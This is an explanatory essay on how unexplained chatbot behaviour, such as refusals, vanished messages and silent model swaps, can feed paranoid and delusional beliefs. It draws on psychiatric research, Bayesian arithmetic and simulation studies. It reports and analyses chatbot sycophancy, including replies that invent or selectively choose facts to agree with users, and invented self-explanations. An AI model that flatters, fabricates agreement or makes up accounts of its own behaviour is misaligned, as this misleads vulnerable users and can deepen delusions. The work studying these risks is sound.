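# How unexplained chatbot behaviour feeds delusional and paranoid beliefs

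## Delusions, chatbots and the hidden causes of chatbot behaviour

Since 2023, psychiatrists have warned that some people might develop or deepen delusions during long conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Journalists and clinicians have reported cases since 2025. Most explanations concern chatbots that agree with their users too readily, but chatbot behaviour that users cannot explain may also contribute. When a chatbot declined a request, a message disappeared from the screen, or a chatbot's familiar manner changed overnight, some users took this as proof that their belief was right.

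*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of possible mechanisms, quotes an exchange that shows how this can begin. A user of Google's Gemini regarded a chatbot character, Xia, as his romantic partner, and at one point he believed she was gone. In what he called "full panic mode", he asked, "Why cant I reach you". The chatbot replied, "You have reached me. I am right here," but did not explain why she had seemed to be gone.

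Anyone in his position could explain such a gap in two ways, both consistent with what the user saw. The ordinary explanation is that a voice session timed out or a connection dropped, and the software started again. A delusional explanation is that somebody cut Xia off on purpose because of what she and the user had discovered together, and that her return shows she found a way past them. The ordinary explanation is far more likely and doesn't assume that anyone interfered.

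Xia is a persona, a named character with a consistent manner that a chatbot plays or seems to have. The silence is an anomaly, meaning chatbot behaviour that the user did not expect and cannot explain.

### What counts as a delusion

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*). This definition depends much more on how a person holds a belief than on how strange the belief sounds.

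Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, disordered thought and hallucinations, which are perceptions with no external cause. (Engineers also use "hallucination" in an unrelated sense, for a false statement in a chatbot's output.) A person can have delusions with few other symptoms and carry on with much of daily life, a condition psychiatrists call delusional disorder.

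A person with a persecutory belief thinks that someone is watching, plotting against or harming them. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 sources on delusions about technology. It describes persecutory delusions as the most prevalent kind and places persecutory beliefs on a continuum with milder experiences such as ideas of reference, in which a person feels that a neutral event carries a message meant for them.

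Suppose a woman notices that her chatbot's tone has turned cold and concludes that the company has swapped the model to silence her. If she drops the idea after finding that she had changed a setting herself, she has made a mistake. If she spends her evenings on the idea and defends it heatedly, but can still admit when questioned that she may be wrong, psychiatrists would call it an overvalued idea. If she instead picked up a version of it on a forum where thousands of people believe the company silences users in general, it is a shared conspiracy theory. Psychiatrists have traditionally been slow to diagnose a delusion when a person's community holds the same belief. A delusion is usually about the believer in particular, and nothing anyone shows her will change her mind.

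If she now treats the record of her own settings as something the company forged, her belief has become self-sealing, meaning that she takes evidence against it as evidence for it. Conspiracy theories can be self-sealing too, so this feature alone does not settle a diagnosis. Bokhari and colleagues ask clinicians to distinguish between proportionate worries about privacy, overvalued conspiracy beliefs and fixed delusional conviction, which they think takes some technical knowledge as well as psychiatric training. They also cite research in which people more prone to delusions were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories about COVID-19, which suggests that the categories lack sharp boundaries.

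Part of her suspicion might be correct, since companies do swap models. Her certainty that they did it because of her would still need explaining.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

In 2025 the press adopted the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which people lose touch with reality during long chatbot conversations. Ashleigh Golden, who teaches psychiatry at Stanford, pointed out in an explainer carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the term was not in any diagnostic manual, though she thought it described a real and worrying pattern. Many clinicians dislike the term, for different reasons.

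Karthik Sarma, a resident in psychiatry at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that the phrase "AI psychosis" implies that AI directly causes the psychosis. He has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause, and heavy chatbot use might likewise be a symptom. It might also make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because it doesn't specify which of these is happening.

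James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, objects to the word "psychosis" in "AI psychosis". In *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson reproduces his remarks from a 2025 WIRED article. MacCabe sees no evidence that AI affects any feature of psychosis except delusions, and prefers the term "AI delusional disorder". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that published accounts mention hallucinations and thought disorder far less often than delusions, which supports him on this point.

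For John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, the trouble is that the label covers too much. He tells Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that any case in which AI plays some part now gets the same name. With Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux he has proposed asking what role the chatbot played:

- As a catalyst, it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them.
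- As an amplifier, it worsens an illness that the person already has. Torous imagines a patient who manages well until a simulated romance keeps them awake night after night.
- As a co-author, it adds to a developing story that pushes the person towards risky acts.
- As an object, it is what the delusion is about. The person may credit it with a mind, or see it as an instrument of persecution.

Based on what hospitals and clinics see, Torous is confident that the catalyst role is very rare, and he adds that it is very hard to prove. The roles can also overlap, because a chatbot that is part of a delusion can later help the user develop it. A user who takes a refusal as a sign of a plot has made the chatbot an object of the belief, whatever other role it may have played.

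Others keep the contested terms but qualify them. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use the press's term as a description but reject it as a diagnosis. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* applies it to both new and existing delusions. Tong and colleagues favour "AI-induced psychosis" because it names the technology that comes before the symptoms, but they say "induced" makes no causal claim, although the word usually implies one. The term has still caught on. Psychiatric News used it in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), which reported on a study of hospital records.

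Augustin and colleagues define "AI-associated delusions" as persistent false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up through sustained interaction. A run of conversation in which they develop such a belief together is often called a delusional spiral. Their definition excludes someone who sees one refusal, closes the window and comes to believe in a plot alone. A broader definition includes that person by covering any delusion that arises or worsens alongside chatbot use. It rightly makes no claim about cause, since Augustin and colleagues find that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

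### Machines in earlier delusions

People had delusions about machines long before computers existed. In 1810 John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a distant "air loom" controlled him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the Austrian psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk wrote about patients who blamed their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations on an "influencing machine". According to Bokhari and colleagues' summary of Tausk's paper, these machines drew on the most advanced technology of the day but remained partly inexplicable.

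In later records, the machines in patients' delusions change with the technology of the time. A study of Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 found that delusions of influence and control increased after radio and television arrived. In a recent American cohort, 104 of 201 patients with delusions described technological themes, and the odds of such themes rose by about 15 per cent with each year of admission between 2016 and 2024. That estimate comes from one clinic, and its margin of error runs from almost no increase to about 31 per cent. Other reports describe patients whose delusions involved the internet although they had never used it. They had taken the theme from the culture around them, so a person can develop such a delusion without personal experience of a baffling device.

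Bokhari and colleagues cite an analysis by Hirjak and Fuchs, who argue that machines lend themselves to delusions partly because modern devices produce effects at a distance through mechanisms nobody can see. Chatbots share this property and, unlike television, also answer the user. Torous remarks that he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, because television communicates in only one direction.

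In 2023, before any cases had reached the clinical literature, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued, according to Augustin and colleagues, that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He gave two reasons: the exchanges feel realistic, and the technology is so complex that it leaves room for limited understanding and paranoia. Most later work has examined the realism, but understanding the role of complexity requires a closer look at the software.

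### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network whose billions of internal numbers have been adjusted to fit a vast body of text. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe the model as predicting likely continuations of a prompt. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

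Developers then train the model further on human judgements of which replies are better. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so this training can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

A user sees a box for typing and a column of replies, but the model receives more text than this. The text usually starts with a system prompt, which gives the date and the company's standing instructions on tone and permitted subjects. Notes saved from earlier chats may follow, and then as much of the current conversation as will fit. A separate program called a router may choose which model receives a message, and filters may check the model's input and output. Products differ in which of these parts they have and how much they reveal about them, but each part can cause odd behaviour that has an ordinary explanation.

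| Hidden part | What the user may notice | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The chatbot raises an odd subject, or avoids a familiar one, in every new chat | The company edited the standing instructions |
| Random sampling | The same question brings an answer on one try and a refusal on the next | The software draws each token by weighted chance, and an early difference changes everything after it |
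| Safety filter that acts late | A reply or a warning appears and then vanishes | A separate program checked the text while it was already on the screen, and the software withdrew it |
| Memory across chats | A new chat contains a private detail that the user does not recall giving | The software saved a note from an earlier chat and added it to the prompt |
| Routing | The tone changes in the middle of a conversation, perhaps just after an emotional message | A program passed that message to a different model from the one the user chose |
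| Silent update | A persona that was warm yesterday is flat today | The company replaced or retrained the model and kept the product's name |
| Loss of early messages | The chatbot contradicts what the two had settled at the start, or no longer uses the user's name | The conversation outgrew the text that the model can take in at once, and the software dropped or shortened the oldest part |

Random sampling is perhaps the hardest of these causes to believe, because people rarely expect a computer to behave differently when nothing has changed. Suppose a chatbot, or a filter around it, has a one-in-ten chance of refusing a borderline question. Someone who asks the question in ten separate chats has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one refusal (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The timing of the refusal is random, but it can easily look significant if the refusal arrives on an anniversary or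 just after a telephone call.

Filtering is most striking when it removes text already on the screen, because the user has seen the words disappear. Eugene Torres, a ChatGPT user, described a warning that vanished in this way, though it is unclear from his account which part of the software removed it. A change to a system prompt can affect all users at once. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made unprompted remarks about South Africa, which the company traced to an unauthorised edit to the prompt.

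The table runs from cause to effect, but a user has to reason from effect to cause. This is difficult because a change in the chatbot's manner could come from a new system prompt, routing, an update or the loss of early messages, and all of these can look alike on the screen. The company can often identify the cause from its logs, but the user usually cannot and has to choose among explanations she may never have heard of.

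Some of the ordinary explanations also partly confirm what a suspicious user believes. A filter is a program that really does check the conversation, and a router that reacts to signs of distress really does change the model because of what the user wrote. In these cases, a friend who insists that nothing happened is wrong, and the user may know it. It is more accurate to say that the user's message triggered an automatic rule that applies to everyone.

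### Why asking the chatbot does not settle the matter

When a chatbot gives a puzzling reply, the obvious step is to ask it why. It will nearly always give a reason, but very often this is an invented self-explanation, a plausible but unfounded account of its behaviour.

The simplest reason is that these events can take place outside the text the model works from. If a filter deletes a message after the model has produced it, or a router sends one question elsewhere, the conversation may hold no record of this. When the user then asks "Why did your last message disappear?", the model has no information about any disappearance and generates a likely continuation of the question. Xia's reply, "I am right here", is an example. It suits a frightened message, and would have suited it equally well after a network fault, a time-out or a mistake by the user.

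A chatbot can sometimes base its explanation on something the user can check. It can report an error notice that the software has placed in its text, and if it has web access, it may find the company's page on service faults.

A chatbot's behaviour is no easier to explain when the cause lies inside the model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in writing but not what the network had done.

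Models may have some access to their own internal states. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an October 2025 Anthropic paper. He planted the pattern of activity for a concept inside a model, then asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about one time in five, which is evidence that self-reports sometimes reflect internal states. But a user who reads one explanation in an ordinary chat can't tell whether it is accurate, and a laboratory test with a planted concept is very different from a question about a missing message.

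The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Did the company order you to stop talking to me?" already suggests an explanation, and the easiest reply accepts it. Augustin and colleagues cite work by Dubois and others suggesting that chatbots reply more sycophantically when users state their beliefs with more certainty and in the first person. A frightened and convinced user would therefore tend to receive the least independent answer. Augustin and colleagues also report that longer, more elaborate explanations raise people's confidence in an answer even when they don't make it more accurate. Asking the same question neutrally in several fresh chats can expose invented explanations, because they often differ from one another. Agreement between the answers proves little, since the same model may produce the same plausible error each time.

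### What developers themselves can explain

A company can usually find out whether its filter deleted a message, but it is harder to find out why the model produced that message. Developers design the training process, which sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, and nobody writes those numbers by hand. Interpretability research tries to find out how models work internally. On its interpretability team's research page, Anthropic says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

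Two leading laboratories are putting less of their interpretability effort into a complete account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team had mainly pursued this long-term goal, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues had announced a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey gives urgent safety needs as a reason for Anthropic's change, and a change of priorities does not necessarily mean that either laboratory considers a complete account out of reach.

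Many chatbots write out some reasoning before they answer, but Lindsey reports a growing concern that more of the models' thinking happens internally, without appearing in words. Users may therefore be wrong to treat the written reasoning as a view of how the model works. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

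Some researchers are less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. He offers this as a working hypothesis, but if he is right, the outlook for explaining models is much better than many researchers had feared. Someone would still have to use that knowledge to explain a particular reply, and get the explanation to the person who was alarmed by the reply.

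## Theories of how an unexplained event becomes evidence

A user who cannot find out why her chatbot refused a request is left to guess the reason. Most people settle on a mundane explanation or forget about it. Research on psychosis offers several accounts of why some people do not. They may feel that the event is more important than it is, reach a conclusion on too little evidence and then hold on to it, or see an intention where there was only a mechanism. Nearly all of this research began before chatbots existed, and larger studies have since weakened some of its best-known findings.

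### When ordinary things feel significant

Salience is the quality that makes something grab attention and seem to matter. In *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience* (2003), the psychiatrist Kapur starts from the idea that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, attaches salience to things linked with reward or punishment. In psychosis, he argues, the brain releases dopamine at the wrong times, so that trivial sights and thoughts feel important. This can last for days or years. One patient he quotes felt "some overwhelming significance". The delusion comes later, as the patient's explanation of the feeling, and it brings relief. The patient then looks for confirmation and finds it in strangers' glances, newspaper headlines and newscasters' lapel pins.

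In Kapur's theory, a sense of importance arises internally and then attaches to an event, which need not be odd. A chatbot's refusal or a lapel pin could serve about equally well. Making chatbots more predictable might therefore do little to prevent delusions, because someone who already has this feeling would probably attach it to something else. But a vanished message is odd in itself, and Kapur's theory does little to explain why people with no dopamine disturbance notice it too.

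The biological half of the theory has reasonable support. Kapur cites imaging studies that found raised dopamine production and release in patients with schizophrenia while they were psychotic. The psychological half is less well supported. In *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024) graded 128 results from 16 meta-analyses. They found moderate-quality evidence of a very large association between aberrant salience and mild experiences that resemble psychotic symptoms, but only in healthy people. Aberrant salience was measured with a questionnaire, and asking people whether trivial things feel significant may be close to asking about the symptoms themselves.

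Neumann and Linscott (2018), in *Aberrant Salience*, compared a questionnaire on aberrant salience with a computer task in 30 people with schizophrenia, 33 with anxiety and 30 with no disorder. The schizophrenia group scored highest on the questionnaire but did not differ from the people with no disorder on the task's behavioural measure. *The association between aberrant salience and psychotic experiences in general population twins* describes a similar split in the wider literature, where two studies linked aberrant salience to psychotic experiences below the clinical threshold and two others with similar designs did not.

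### Deciding early and holding on

*Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis* describes the beads task, the usual test of hasty reasoning. A researcher draws beads one at a time from one of two jars, which hold two colours in opposite proportions, and the participant decides which jar they came from. Researchers count a decision after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions. This standard is rough, because if the jars are split 85 to 15, two beads of the same colour already make one jar 97 per cent likely.

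Jumping to conclusions, or deciding on little evidence, was long the best-known reasoning bias in psychosis. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, a review, counts more than 50 studies, most of which found hasty decisions in people with delusions and psychosis. The link with psychosis still looks real. Samson and colleagues put the difference between patients and healthy people at medium to large, on moderate evidence. The evidence for a link with delusions in particular is weaker. *Psychosis, delusions and the "jumping to conclusions" reasoning bias* (Taylor, Dudley and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 studies and found a correlation of only −0.09 between how much evidence people gathered and how severe their delusions were, with a margin of error that included zero. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025) pooled 42 studies of 7,604 people and found no meaningful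 relationship, but it leaves open the possibility that the tasks or questionnaires are poor measures.

General intelligence may explain much of the difference that remains. *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability* compared 817 patients in a first episode of psychosis with 1,294 people from the general population. IQ statistically accounted for 79 per cent of the difference between the groups, and hasty decisions were unrelated to delusions among the patients. In *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, 53 per cent of 300 patients and 41 per cent of 51 healthy people jumped to conclusions, but with so few healthy people, chance could explain the gap. Someone who concludes from one refusal that a company is silencing her has jumped to a conclusion in the everyday sense, but it is much less clear whether she would also decide after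 one bead.

A second bias, the bias against disconfirming evidence, affects how people revise an explanation when they learn something that counts against it. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* describes the standard test. Participants read that Jenny can't fall asleep and rate several explanations. She might be nervous about an exam, worried about her ill mother or excited about Christmas. They then learn that Jenny can't wait for morning. Most people lower their ratings for the exam and the mother, but people with this bias lower them too little.

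A bias against disconfirming evidence seems very similar to delusional thinking, but the evidence for it is thin. McLean, Mattiske and Balzan, in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, found only 8 studies of it to pool, compared with 35 of jumping to conclusions. Samson and colleagues rate the evidence as poor, or at best poor to moderate. McLean and colleagues also pooled 7 studies of a bias against *confirming* evidence, so the difficulty may lie in using any new information.

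The evidence is stronger for belief inflexibility in a broader sense. Samson and colleagues report a medium to large link between inflexibility and how firmly patients hold their delusions, based on moderate to high-quality evidence. However, some of the studies measured inflexibility by asking patients whether they might be mistaken about the delusion, which is close to measuring conviction itself. Samson and colleagues warn that this overlap may have inflated the result.

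### Seeing an intention behind a refusal

Augustin and colleagues connect delusions with overmentalizing, an exaggerated tendency to attribute intentions to others. This seems the most obviously relevant of the biases, since "they blocked me" differs from "it broke" mainly in assuming an intention. The strength of the evidence depends on how narrowly researchers define the bias. Samson and colleagues' review found moderate evidence that people with paranoia differ greatly from controls in how they interpret ambiguous events, and that people with persecutory delusions are moderately more inclined than healthy people to hold others responsible for bad events. But the evidence on the narrower habit of blaming a person when circumstances would explain the event is too poor to support any conclusion.

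Chatbots make it easier for anyone to mistake an unexplained event for evidence. A cash machine that declines a card displays a code, but a chatbot writes "I can't help with that" in the same voice it was using to chat a moment earlier.

Therapies that teach patients to notice such habits have changed them only slightly. Samson and colleagues cite a pooled effect of 0.16 standard deviations for metacognitive training, the best known of these therapies, and the effect was no longer significant when the analysis included only randomised trials.

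### What one refusal is worth

Nobody needs any of these biases to go badly wrong about a refusal. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows why. It multiplies the odds a person gave beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the belief is true with how probable it is if the belief is false:

odds after = odds before × P(refusal | suppressed) ÷ P(refusal | not suppressed)

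A user might ask her chatbot about a solvent that she suspects is getting into her town's water. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that someone is suppressing the subject to hide the truth. She thinks a refusal is 90 per cent likely if that is true and 5 per cent likely if it is not. When the chatbot refuses, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so her odds become 18 to 99 and her belief rises to 15 per cent. She asks twice more and is refused both times. If she treats all three refusals as independent, she multiplies her original odds by 18 three times, reaches odds of about 59 to 1 and is 98 per cent sure.

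That arithmetic is correct, but the 5 per cent is probably too low. Many chatbots have filters against questions about dangerous chemicals, and these may well block 60 per cent of requests like hers, whoever makes them. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1.5, so one refusal would raise her probability from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and three would raise it to 3.3 per cent.

| How often ordinary filters refuse such requests | Belief after one refusal | Belief after three refusals, treated as independent | Belief after one free answer instead |
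|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The rows differ in one number, which the company could estimate from its logs but the user can only guess. She will tend to guess too low, because she sees her own refusal and none of the thousands that other people received that day. If the chatbot has answered nearly everything else she asked, 5 per cent may seem like a high estimate. A company notice that gave the real figure would help her more than a general assurance that nothing is wrong.

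Treating the three refusals as independent was a separate mistake, and it would matter even if the 5 per cent figure were right. If they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8,000. But suppose a filter always refuses requests on a fixed 5 per cent of subjects. If it refuses her first request, it will also refuse the second and third, so the chance of three refusals is still 5 per cent. If suppression would also work through a fixed rule, its chance of producing all three is still 90 per cent. The ratio is then still 18, and her belief should stay at 15 per cent however many times she asks.

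Real systems fall somewhere in between, because random sampling makes some refusals vary from one try to the next. She would learn little from rewording the question if the same filter checks both versions, and more from asking about a different, uncontroversial solvent. If the chatbot refuses that too, the filter is broader than she thought, and the original refusal is weaker evidence.

### When an answer counts as proof too

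If a refusal is evidence of suppression, a full answer must be evidence against it. The user thought a refusal was 90 per cent likely under suppression, so an answer was 10 per cent likely, compared with 95 per cent without suppression. If the chatbot refuses once and then answers the same question in full, her belief should therefore drop from 15 per cent to just under 2 per cent. If a filter would refuse 60 per cent of the time without suppression, an answer is stronger evidence than a refusal, because it divides her odds by 4 while a refusal multiplies them by only 1.5.

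A self-sealing belief breaks this rule. When the chatbot answers freely, the user concludes that the suppressors allowed the answer in order to mislead her. Real censors may do such things, so the idea is not absurd, but it weakens the evidence from a refusal. If she thinks suppressors would answer freely 90 per cent of the time, she must think they would refuse at most 10 per cent of the time. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and her first one should have moved her from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. She can treat either outcome as strong evidence for suppression, but not both. If she expected to be more convinced whatever happened, she should have been more convinced before she asked.

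People make either result seem to support their theory by choosing the probabilities after seeing the result. They also revise the theory. For example, "They suppress it" becomes "they suppress it only when I am close to the truth", which fits a chatbot's refusal and its answer equally well. But a more specific theory has more ways to be false, so it should have started with a lower probability, and few people go back and lower it.

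The same arithmetic explains why a denial from the company barely changes the user's belief. A company would almost certainly deny suppressing the subject whether or not it was doing so. If the chance of a denial is 95 per cent when the company is suppressing the subject and 99 per cent when it is not, a denial lowers a belief of 15.4 per cent to 14.9. The user is right to give the denial little weight, but she would be mistaken to take it as further proof, since an innocent company is at least as likely to issue one. A denial from the chatbot is even weaker evidence when the chatbot has no record of what the filter did, and she may reasonably see it as the company's product defending the company.

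### Feedback between user and chatbot

Unlike the solvent user, who worked alone, most people in reported cases talked their suspicions over with the chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could turn into a loop. The user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it because of its sycophancy and its tendency to adapt to the conversation. She takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply is then based partly on her firmer statement. The paper calls this process bidirectional belief amplification and compares the result to a "single-person echo chamber".

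A simulation tested this idea, with one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing a chatbot. Every conversation began with the user saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and asking whether the team was trying to exclude them. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and the chatbots had one of six response styles, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. A third copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Over 300 conversations, each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the following message. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, after adjusting for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each speaker's own previous level of paranoia.

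The first of these numbers is more useful because it measures how chatbots behave, and it shows that paranoid input tends to produce paranoid output. The second is meant to describe people, but the worried employee was played by a language model, and language models naturally follow the drift of a conversation. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can show little about human thinking. Some of the chatbots were also instructed to reinforce paranoia, and the simulated conversations were ten turns about a missed lunch, whereas some reported cases involved hundreds of hours of chat. Two of the psychiatrists on Dohnány's team have seen similar dynamics in British clinics, and Augustin and colleagues cite chat logs in which sycophancy was common, but neither isolates the loop as a cause.

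Dohnány and colleagues think the loop is stronger when a user feels attached to the chatbot, though they acknowledge that direct evidence for this is limited. In one study they cite, people's beliefs about a general-knowledge task shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, and seeing it as conscious mattered less. A user who feels no attachment to a chatbot might still defer to it because it seems knowledgeable.

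Some papers question the use of "folie à deux", an old psychiatric term for a delusion that a person with psychosis passes to a close companion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and that the classical account treats the second person as merely misled, which may not describe these users. Augustin and colleagues accept the term only as a metaphor, since the chatbot holds no beliefs and there is no ready-made delusion to transmit. Dohnány and colleagues add a similar caveat about their own use of words like "belief". *Speaking to no one* keeps the comparison because the pair in the classical cases were cut off from anyone who might correct them, and a user and a chatbot can likewise settle on a shared reading of events that resists outside correction.

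That last point matters for self-sealing. A person working alone may run out of the energy and ideas needed to explain away a free answer, a denial and a sceptical sister, but a chatbot can produce a new explanation in seconds.

### A model of a rational user

If the loop worked only on people who reason badly, the remedy would be to teach them to reason better. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to find out whether it would also work on someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The question at issue, H, has two possible answers. In their example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous, and H = 1 is true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

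1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The chatbot privately sees two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
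4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The last step can be written as

new belief in H ∝ old belief in H × Σ p′(reply | facts) × p(facts | H)

where the sum runs over the facts that the chatbot might have seen, and p′ is the user's own idea of how it chooses its replies. In the basic version she takes the chatbot to be impartial. Everything that goes wrong comes from the gap between p′ and what the chatbot really does. The chatbot has no aim of persuading her of anything, and it does not know whether H is true.

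With these numbers, a single reply has a likelihood ratio of (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, the same as a refusal from the 60 per cent filter. A user who starts undecided needs twelve more replies supporting the falsehood than supporting the truth to become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often it happened within 100 rounds.

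Users almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot. Spiralling was already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and it rose steadily until, at π = 1, half of all users spiralled. At π = 1 the replies contain no information about vaccines. The user mistakes her own opinion, repeated back to her, for new information, and becomes certain of whichever side she happened to favour early on. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled users too, but significantly less often at every level, so the agreement does harm beyond that of the falsehoods.

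The first remedy they tested was a chatbot that never states a falsehood but, when sycophantic, still chooses the true fact that the user will like best. Spirals became rarer but still increased with π, and the increase was significant from π = 0.1. A calculation from their figures shows how true statements can mislead. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot needs only one of its two facts to suggest danger. If vaccines are safe, the chance of this is 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent. A user who believes that the chatbot picks facts at random expects such replies 40 per cent of the time if vaccines are safe and 60 per cent if they are dangerous, so the 64 per cent she sees is slightly more than she would expect even if they were dangerous.

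The user's doubts protect her at first, because the chatbot supports the true opinion whenever she voices it. But once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, she voices it so often that the average reply makes her more sure of it.

The second remedy was to warn the user. In this version she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how much, and she estimates π from its replies while also estimating H. Spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 they declined, because blatant flattery is easy to spot. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the truthful sycophant misled warned users more often than the lying one did, presumably because selected truths are harder to detect. They compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can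 raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" makes the second result sound worse than it is. A general theorem about likelihood ratios implies that a user who starts undecided and has an accurate picture of the chatbot will reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. The warning therefore removes most of the danger in the model. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when chatbots have so many users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people.

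### How far real users fit the model

A warning probably does less for real users than it does in the simulation. The warned user in the simulation knows exactly which strategies the chatbot might follow and revises her estimate of its sycophancy after every reply, whereas a real warning is only a sentence on a screen. Chandra and colleagues point to transcripts in which Eugene Torres and another ChatGPT user, Allan Brooks, came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept spiralling. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy grew sceptical while others did not mind it. One participant described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

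The model also assumes that the user talks only to the chatbot. A friend, a newspaper or a doctor would give her information that does not depend on her stated opinion, and a little of this would offset much of the chatbot's flattery. The assumption fits isolated users better, and Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated.

The model's user also starts undecided, which suits a question like vaccine safety better than the belief that a chatbot has exposed a conspiracy. Chandra and colleagues say that a more sceptical start lowers all the rates without changing the pattern. A user who starts out thinking the false belief is 1 per cent likely needs 23 more replies supporting it than opposing it to reach 99 per cent, nearly twice as many as a user who starts at 50 per cent. An unexplained refusal could matter here, although the model contains none.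 If a user reads one refusal as the solvent user first did, as 18-to-1 evidence for her belief, it moves her as far as seven agreeable replies would.

The model rests on two further assumptions about what she says. The first is that she voices each opinion in proportion to her belief, whereas many people state only the view they lean towards. If she did that, matters would be worse, because the truthful sycophant would start pushing her towards the falsehood at 50 per cent confidence, not 71. The second is that she means what she says. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that might lie behind a statement such as "ChatGPT is conscious", among them pretence, loyalty to an online community and imaginative play. A user who is playing along with a story may voice the false opinion for weeks without believing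 it more. The chatbot would respond as it would to a sincere believer, and the transcript would look like a spiral.

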